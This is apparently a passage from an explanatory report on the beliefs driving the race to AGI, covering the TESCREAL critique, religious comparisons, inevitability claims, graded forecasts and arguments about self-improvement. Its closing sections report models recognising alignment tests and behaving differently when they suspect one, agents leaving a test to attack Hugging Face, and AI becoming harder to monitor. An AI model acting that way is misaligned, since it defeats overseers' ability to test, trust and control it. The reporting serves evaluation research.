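Some remedies help with both kinds of harm. An outside auditor can test a system for racial bias as well as for dangerous abilities, and a company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent both. The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists lost jobs and civil liberties alongside extinction. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But other remedies address only one kind of harm. Research on aligning a superintelligence does not raise the wages of people who label data, and a treaty that limits computing power could leave police surveillance unchanged.

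### The charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the belief's values as well as its effects. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies that they think drive the race to build AGI. This report has already mentioned transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism and effective altruism. The other two are cosmism, whose supporters look forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through the universe, and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future when choosing what to do now.

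*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents Gebru and Torres's paper as an explanation of how AGI became such a dominant goal. They trace the values behind that goal to the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America. Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, and more than 30 American states passed laws that let officials sterilise people they considered unfit. Gebru and Torres argue that the movement's prejudices, including racism and contempt for disabled and poor people, are still widespread among those building AGI. They say the result is AI that harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while its makers use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

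Some of the historical links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist, as Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* notes. Yudkowsky announced his plan for the singularity on the extropians' mailing list, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI.

However, an idea's origins can't show that it is wrong. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Jezos cites, was also a eugenicist. He largely invented the randomised experiment, which doctors now use to test medicines, and people don't generally distrust vaccine trials because of what he believed about the poor.

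The belief's ancestry in eugenics would matter if the old attitudes survived among people who hold the belief today. The young Yudkowsky thought intelligence was unfairly distributed and wanted everyone to have more of it, which is nearly the opposite of wanting to stop some people from having children. But he and the eugenicists both treated intelligence as extremely important, and a critic can reasonably fear that people who rank others by intelligence will care less about those they rank low. This fear is most justified about those who would let superior machines take humanity's place.

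It is harder to show that such attitudes cause the harm AI systems do. Face recognition makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people partly because its training data included too few of them, and companies with no interest in AGI have sold systems with this fault. Carelessness and commercial pressure would explain the same harm without any ideology.

Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on the history either. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks and work out how to make each one safe. A program that reads X-rays is easier to test than one that people might use for anything. But the advice faces the same problem as Karnofsky's preference for tools over agents. Companies build what customers will pay for, so those who want narrow systems need some way to keep companies from building broader ones.

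### Are accelerationists and doomers one family?

Torres, a former transhumanist who wrote alongside some of the movement's leading figures, told Religion News Service that effective altruists and effective accelerationists disagree mainly about timing. In Torres's account, both want to colonise space and build a civilisation that spans many galaxies, but many effective altruists don't think society is ready for superintelligence yet.

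The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan partly agrees in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Brennan compares the situation to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting, even though the two parties seem to agree about nothing. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise disagree about whether AI will save or kill everyone, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will greatly shape the future. The label can help outsiders, who will find the argument baffling if they don't know about such assumptions.

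Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting all of them. An effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Brennan later told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or surround the Sun with machines that collect its energy. This fits poorly with the essay, which says that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect the future to become very strange very quickly. If the later description is right, Andreessen has less in common with Yudkowsky than even Brennan allowed.

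The label covers both people who want a worldwide shutdown and people who want no limits at all, so it is little help in predicting what they will do or how fast they think AI should be developed. It is more useful for identifying assumptions that both sides share and seldom question, such as that most people want their descendants to become a galactic civilisation. This raises the problem of consent again, because if people don't want that future, even a cautious plan for it lacks their agreement.

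Torres also argues that longtermists care about AI for the wrong reason. For a longtermist, the worst part of extinction is that trillions of future people would never be born, not that eight billion people would die. Torres fears that such large numbers could justify almost any harm to people alive today. Brennan answers that most people who worry about AI expect it within their own lifetimes, so they and Torres disagree about facts and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

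Brennan is largely right about that, because someone who counts only living people can also favour delay. But philosophy does matter when a long delay would remove only a little risk, because a total utilitarian would favour the delay even though it would leave people now alive worse off overall. Brennan also argues that longtermists treat the most extreme conclusions of such reasoning as paradoxes to solve, not as instructions, and have seldom acted on them.

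In the essay, Brennan also attacks Torres's own vision of the future. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and ending economic growth. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96% now, and asks what would happen to premature babies in a society that gave up controlling nature. This is a strong objection to those proposals, but it doesn't apply to the advice in Torres's paper with Gebru, because people can prefer narrow AI systems to AGI without giving up incubators.

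The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that calling it polemical was subjective, and that a dangerous and often racist movement deserved some anger. Lazar's point about history seems sound. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies. Companies that only wanted money would also race to build a machine that could do most jobs, so profit is enough to explain why so many joined the race, though the ideologies may explain why a few founders started so early.

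Torres blames effective altruists for driving AI forward, while Trump's officials blame them for holding it back. Both sides can find evidence in grants from the movement's donors.

### Saviours, end times and sects

The comparison with religion is older than the acronym. The Social Science Research Council cites the scholar Robert Geraci's 2008 article on "Apocalyptic AI" and says that in futurist stories, as in many Jewish and Christian ones, a time of upheaval has to come before paradise. Yudkowsky had tried to keep mysticism out of the movement with his *Singularitarian Principles*.

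Farrell begins his comparison with the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon, who two centuries ago proposed a religion of progress, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct humanity. The economist Hayek later described with some pleasure how the religion broke up into feuding sects. Farrell thinks AI engineers are going through a similar schism, between a sect that worships progress and now honours Hayek as a saint, and another that lives in terror of godlike machines.

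Torres finds most elements of Christian theology in the belief. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that the belief has more influence than most of the world's religions. The table lists the features these writers compare, with an objection to each.

| Feature | Where critics see it | Why it fits imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Salvation | Immortality, an end to suffering and a home among the stars | Believers expect engineers to provide these, and many think they may fail |
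| End times | The singularity as Rapture, extinction as the last judgement | People can influence the outcome, and it doesn't depend on who deserves what |
| Resurrection | Frozen bodies that future doctors might revive | It relies on well-preserved tissue and may not work |
| Founders and scripture | Vinge's essay, Kurzweil's books, and a manifesto in which Andreessen writes "we believe" 113 times | Followers openly contradict the founders, and Yudkowsky rejected his own early doctrine |
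| Sects | Accelerationists against doomers | They argue over risks that evidence could raise or lower |
| Apostates | Torres, who calls themself one, and Barnett, whom a campaigner called a traitor | Political parties and football clubs have them too |

Brennan doesn't mind some of the comparison to religion. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and Brennan is "all for religion" if that means a community working together towards a better world.

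Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses the harsher word "cult" for billionaires who, she writes, want a world where other people are superfluous. She thinks politicians have accepted the movement's conclusions, such as that AI will transform every workplace, while avoiding its stranger beliefs about uploading minds and creating a successor species. She used to think these ideas were too silly to debate, but changed her mind in 2025 when she saw how much power the people who held them had gained.

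Maréchal is right that voters should know what powerful people believe, but her description fits few of the believers. She writes that they expect omniscient and omnipotent beings and want them as soon as possible. Altman now asks for limits on how far AI may exceed people, and Yudkowsky wants nobody to build such AI. A cult usually has a leader whom members may not contradict, and it cuts members off from outsiders. The people in this argument publish their disagreements, leave to found rival companies and work alongside thousands of colleagues who don't share their views.

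Nearly every side has called another a cult. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that only law could prevent extinction. Andreessen nevertheless blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". The alleged crime shows that frightening predictions can influence someone dangerous, which is a reason to state them carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether they are true.

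### Does the comparison explain the splits?

The comparison with sects explains some of the bitterness. People often argue most fiercely with those who share nearly all their beliefs, because each side thinks the other should know better. "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran," Brennan told Religion News Service. Brennan has regularly attended parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity to extinction. The comparison also helps explain why Mechanize's launch caused such an uproar among effective altruists, who had paid little attention to many other companies doing similar work.

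But the splits would probably exist without anything like faith. Suppose two people want to save as many living people as possible, and both expect a year's delay to remove a tenth of the danger. One thinks the danger is 20%, so the delay removes two percentage points, well over the 0.6 needed to justify it by the break-even calculation. The other thinks the danger is 1%, so the delay removes 0.1 points, far less than the 0.75 needed. Although they share a goal and a method, each concludes that the other's policy would lead to millions more deaths.

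One way to tell faith from estimation is to see whether people change their minds for stated reasons. Yudkowsky stopped trying to build superintelligence quickly once he saw what his design would have done. Karnofsky came to take the danger more seriously, and Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face when he called for a slower pace. But Barnett complained that slowing AI down had become a sacred value for effective altruists, and some people on every side seem able to fit any event into their existing views. Because religious believers also change their minds, this test is more useful for judging individuals than movements.

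None of this can show whether the predictions are true, because that depends on what people can build. Farrell calls both camps "accidental by-products of science fiction", and their founders did read a lot of it. But a forecast can come from a novel and still be right. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year, and later helped to start the project that built the bomb.

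Sceptics point out that many religious groups have announced that the end or paradise was near, and so far all of them have been wrong. Thousands of Americans expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844 because the preacher William Miller and his followers had calculated the date from the Bible. This record is a good reason to demand strong evidence for similar claims. But Miller's followers could check their forecast only by waiting for the day, whereas forecasts about AI depend on what AI systems can do and how quickly they improve, both of which people can measure along the way.

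The comparison with religion is also a useful warning about motives. Torres has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after they left the evangelical faith of their childhood. Anyone who badly wants to live forever should be especially careful when judging evidence that they might. This warning applies more to the hope of a benevolent singularity than to the fear of extinction, since few people want to believe their children will die. But fear can distort judgement too, and a person who expects to save the world may enjoy feeling important.

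### Claims that AGI is inevitable

Drago called the Mechanize founders' view "technocalvinism", alluding to the Calvinist belief that God had already decided who would be saved. Maréchal objects to a more common version of the idea, in which politicians and journalists treat a transformation by AI as something to which people "can only adapt". If she is right, the objection about consent is never considered, because there is no point in asking permission for something that will happen anyway.

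Many people seem resigned to superhuman AI. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most Americans wanted slow, regulated development of advanced AI, yet a majority expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway. A company can't treat that expectation as agreement, just as a landlord can't assume that a tenant who expects to be evicted has agreed to it.

Scholars such as Fisher and Severini have begun to study these claims in their own right. In a survey, O'Donovan and colleagues linked the belief that AGI is inevitable with support for fast development, but the survey can't show which came first. People who think AGI is coming regardless may see no point in delay, or people who want it soon may find it comforting to think that nobody could have stopped it.

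Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Suppose two companies would each rather slow down if the other does too. Each values slowing down together at 10, racing while the other slows down at 8, racing together at 4, and slowing down while the other races at 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival races, then racing is worth 8 − 4*q* on average and slowing down is worth 10 − 10*q*, so racing is the better choice when *q* is above one-third. Two companies that each see a 40% chance of the other racing will therefore both race, and each can then say it was right to expect the other to race. If each could convince the other that the chance was only 20%, both would slow down.

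So people who announce that nobody can stop AI are affecting the outcome as well as predicting it. Some of them also profit from saying so. Maréchal writes that when SpaceX went public in June 2026, a major part of its pitch to investors was that the industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. Investors will pay more for a company's shares if they think its success is certain.

Warnings that AI might destroy the world could also be a sales technique, since they imply that the product is very powerful. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought the companies' leaders gave such warnings as marketing, but about half thought they meant them. Marketing can't explain why people who sell no AI, including many who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, give the same warnings. It also doesn't easily explain Anthropic's six-week delay, which reduced the company's lead. A leader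 can be sincere and still benefit from the publicity, and neither the sincerity nor the benefit shows whether the danger is real.

Governments have sometimes held back a technology that looked inevitable. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many people assumed that a cloned human would soon follow. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and thirty years later nobody has credibly shown that it has happened. But human cloning was much easier to give up than superintelligence would be, because a cloned baby offers states no military advantage and companies no large market.

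## How well have the belief's predictions held up?

People have been forecasting superhuman machines for more than sixty years, so some of their dates have already passed. Good wrote in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did. In March 1993, Vinge predicted superhuman machines within thirty years. That deadline arrived the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was impressive but nowhere near superhuman at most kinds of work. Vinge also said he would be surprised only if it happened after 2030, so the wider version of his forecast has four years left.

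Vinge also expected that, if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware kept improving. He predicted that automation would move into increasingly high-level jobs and eventually cause true technological unemployment. Automation has begun to move into those jobs, but it hasn't caused such unemployment, at least not on a scale that can be clearly distinguished from other causes in employment figures.

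Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045) have not yet passed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites surveys from the 2010s in which the typical AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the 2050s. Kurzweil's 2029 date looked eccentric compared with those estimates, but it no longer does.

A date can turn out about right even if the theory behind it is wrong. Kurzweil's theory is that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Other people have fitted curves to the past and been badly wrong. Fisher and Severini describe the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 three researchers fitted a curve to world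 population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was a little over 8 billion.

### Forecasts since 2024

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

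| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by how long it takes a skilled person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
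| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The problem in the last row, about the equations for flowing fluids, was one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict in July 2025 that AI would succeed in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

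Todd blames two mistakes for his forecasts of AI progress being too slow. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one, in case the faster pace didn't last. He also misread low scores. On the curve that AI progress tends to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that fails nearly every question may be much closer to passing than it looks.

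Not everyone who has graded AI predictions agrees with him. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve high-profile predictions. Five had come due by August, and only one came true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the four that failed, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that agents would join the workforce that year.

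Five predictions are a very small sample, and the ledger counts a forecast that came true a few months late as a miss. Amodei's forecast seems to be one of these, at least for his own company, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code by June 2026. Todd also thinks company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly, and expects what they promise within six months to arrive in six to eighteen. Hinton's forecast would still be a miss with that much extra time.

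*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, by the same arithmetic, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to take longer, because they don't think companies can keep adding computing power and staff as quickly as they have.

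Most of these forecasts concern tests, and test scores can overstate a model's ability. METR reports in its *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, that the people in charge of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular programming test. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, including Todd, were right. Of these forecasts, that one counts most against the belief in coming abundance.

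### Thorstad's doubts about self-improvement

AI can beat forecasts year after year without starting an intelligence explosion. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase in intelligence takes nearly 350 years at 2% growth a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, it takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite in the eighteenth month.

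Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he sees several obstacles. One is that research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 each unit of research achieved only an eighteenth as much as in 1971. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks are another obstacle, for the same reason they hold back economic growth. Physics also sets limits, since the best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

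Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, protein folding and weather prediction, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has risen by roughly equal steps. The chess example is weak, because a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every five years is therefore improving steadily in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. Nobody has a natural scale for intelligence, which weakens both this argument and any claim that a machine will be "a thousand times" smarter than a person. Thorstad asks believers to explain what such numbers mean.

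Thorstad's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer always builds a proportionately more intelligent system. His example was Turing, who was somewhat more able than the average person and helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. We can't infer from it that the hundredth round of self-improvement would go as well as the first.

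Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This matters because many of the hopes and fears about AI don't require an intelligence explosion. An AI several times better than today's might cure diseases or take over the internet, even if it never became a thousand times more intelligent than its makers.

People who model the explosion often reduce the dispute to one number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls it *r*:

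*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

*r* corresponds to λ/β in economists' growth equation, so once AI does all the software research, progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Estimates of *r* from past progress may be too high. Many new algorithms help more in larger training runs, and companies have kept enlarging their runs, whereas an explosion driven by software alone would have to run on roughly the same computers. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a year's new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient by the usual method but only 2.5 times as efficient if the training run stays the same size. If research inputs tripled that year, *r* would be 1.1 by the usual method (ln 3.3 / ln 3) but 0.83 after the correction (ln 2.5 / ln 3), which is below the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion. Davidson expects the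 real correction to be small, but even a small one could be decisive if *r* is close to 1. He asks AI companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most dramatic evidence of faster progress comes from the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) compares how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed set of the company's own code that was kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

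The ratio is so large partly because the earlier pace was so slow. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while OpenAI made its progress in the later stages of training. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary human work could explain the faster progress that followed, because OpenAI fixed the problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining, applied two years of saved-up research at once, and had plenty of spare computing power. The measurement is also in doubt, since OpenAI admits that the set of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

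Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use several pieces of output, which a score for predicting text would miss. In any case, abilities are hard to predict from a loss figure. According to Yudkowsky, "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

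Epoch AI did find an earlier speed-up in three of the four broader measures it examined, at about the time companies began training models to reason at length. The fourth measure, which showed none, allows a model five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but that neither company sped up twice. Anthropic may therefore have made the same change in training a year later. If so, AI help with research is not needed to explain Anthropic's speed-up.

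This bears on one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slower pace, which was that AI was speeding up its own development. The faster progress in pretraining looks real, but its cause is much less certain. AI certainly helps. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineers at the leading companies 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and later 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. One of METR's notes puts the gain for individual Anthropic researchers above twofold, because contributors there merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. But METR (2026) also warns that reports of AI's contributions to research over-represent successes, and that any effect on capabilities is delayed until a company has built the contribution into a model.

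Those successes include AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, and AI-assisted records in a contest to train the small model NanoGPT fastest. METR finds it difficult to judge how much these successes add compared with human effort. OpenAI's falling loss doesn't settle the question, because it measures what people, AI and a great deal of computing power achieved together.

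Some forecasters expect AI to contribute much more to AI research soon. In a note METR published in February 2026, its researcher Thomas Kwa used a simple model to project that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them.

For now, bottlenecks limit the effect. If engineering takes up half of a project's time, making the engineers 1.6 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.2 times as fast. An intelligence explosion would require AI to take over the other stages too, including invention.

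So AI now contributes a good deal to AI research, which makes Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence easier to meet than when he made it. But his reply to Chalmers still applies. A few months of fast progress are only one stretch of a curve, and nobody outside the companies can yet calculate *r*.

### What the benefits look like so far

Mathematics has changed the most. Besides the Millennium Prize problem, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, according to Todd. He had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights.

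This is the kind of sudden advance that believers hope for, though in a field that suits AI unusually well. A proof doesn't require a laboratory or a clinical trial, and a computer can often check it.

In medicine the evidence is more modest and takes much longer to collect. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results of a Swedish mammogram trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance, and the trial doesn't show whether the AI saved lives.

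The researchers recruited the women in 2021 and 2022 and published the full results in January 2026, because they had to wait to see which cancers appeared between screenings. A more intelligent program would not have shortened that wait. The trial is also weak evidence for the benefits of superintelligence in particular, since the software only reads mammograms. It fits at least as well with the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, and of Gebru and Torres, that people can get many of the benefits from narrow systems.

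Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That would require medical research to move about ten times as fast, so clinical trials would have to speed up as well as discovery. Slow trials are the kind of bottleneck that Jones and Thorstad describe.

### Do more capable models behave well?

To test whether models take unsafe actions, developers give them a task and an opportunity to break the rules. A good result is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside tests, and recent models often identify their situation as a possible test.

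The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. In another of METR's notes, researchers used AI investigators to compare 19 alignment tests with 36 ability tests. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a temptation looked planted.

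An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model breaks the rules 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test scenarios, testers will see it break the rules about 3% of the time. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it will break the rules in about 45% of them. A model that breaks the rules 3% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would get about the same test score, so the testers couldn't tell the two apart.

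Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may break rules it thinks have no real purpose. But rule-breaking can do real harm when the test isn't sealed, as it did when OpenAI's agents left theirs and attacked Hugging Face. Developers can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning or build more realistic tests, but models are getting better at recognising tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

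None of this supports or refutes the young Yudkowsky's hope that intelligence brings good values with it. Developers train their models to behave well, and nobody has seen how a highly capable model would behave without that training.

### The claims against the record

| Claim | Record to December 2026 | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| People can build superintelligence | Partly supported: AI has solved mathematical problems that defeated experts, but it doesn't outdo experts in most fields | AI that invents research methods as good as the best human ones |
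| They will build it soon | Supported so far by the pace since 2024, though Good's date and several company leaders' dates have passed | Kurzweil's 2029 and Vinge's 2030 |
| AI will improve itself faster and faster | Not shown: AI helps with the research, but outsiders can't tell how much of the progress comes from it | Companies' figures for *r*, over several generations of models |
| The outcome can be very good | Supported for particular benefits, not yet for abundance or long life | Treatments that reach patients much sooner, and growth well above 2% a year |
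| A very good outcome is likely | Not tested, because no superintelligence exists and today's models often suspect a test | Tests that models cannot recognise |
| Faster development makes the outcome better | Not tested | Evidence of how much safer a model becomes with extra time |

The last claim is the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun history at a slower pace, but companies could still collect some evidence. Anthropic expects to spend at least six extra weeks making its next model safer, and it could publish how the model behaves before and after that work. For 2027, Lorica plans to track AI's share of the work of building new models and whether people are getting any better at monitoring it. If AI's share grows much faster than people's ability to monitor it, rapid development will look more dangerous, however much it has helped mathematicians.
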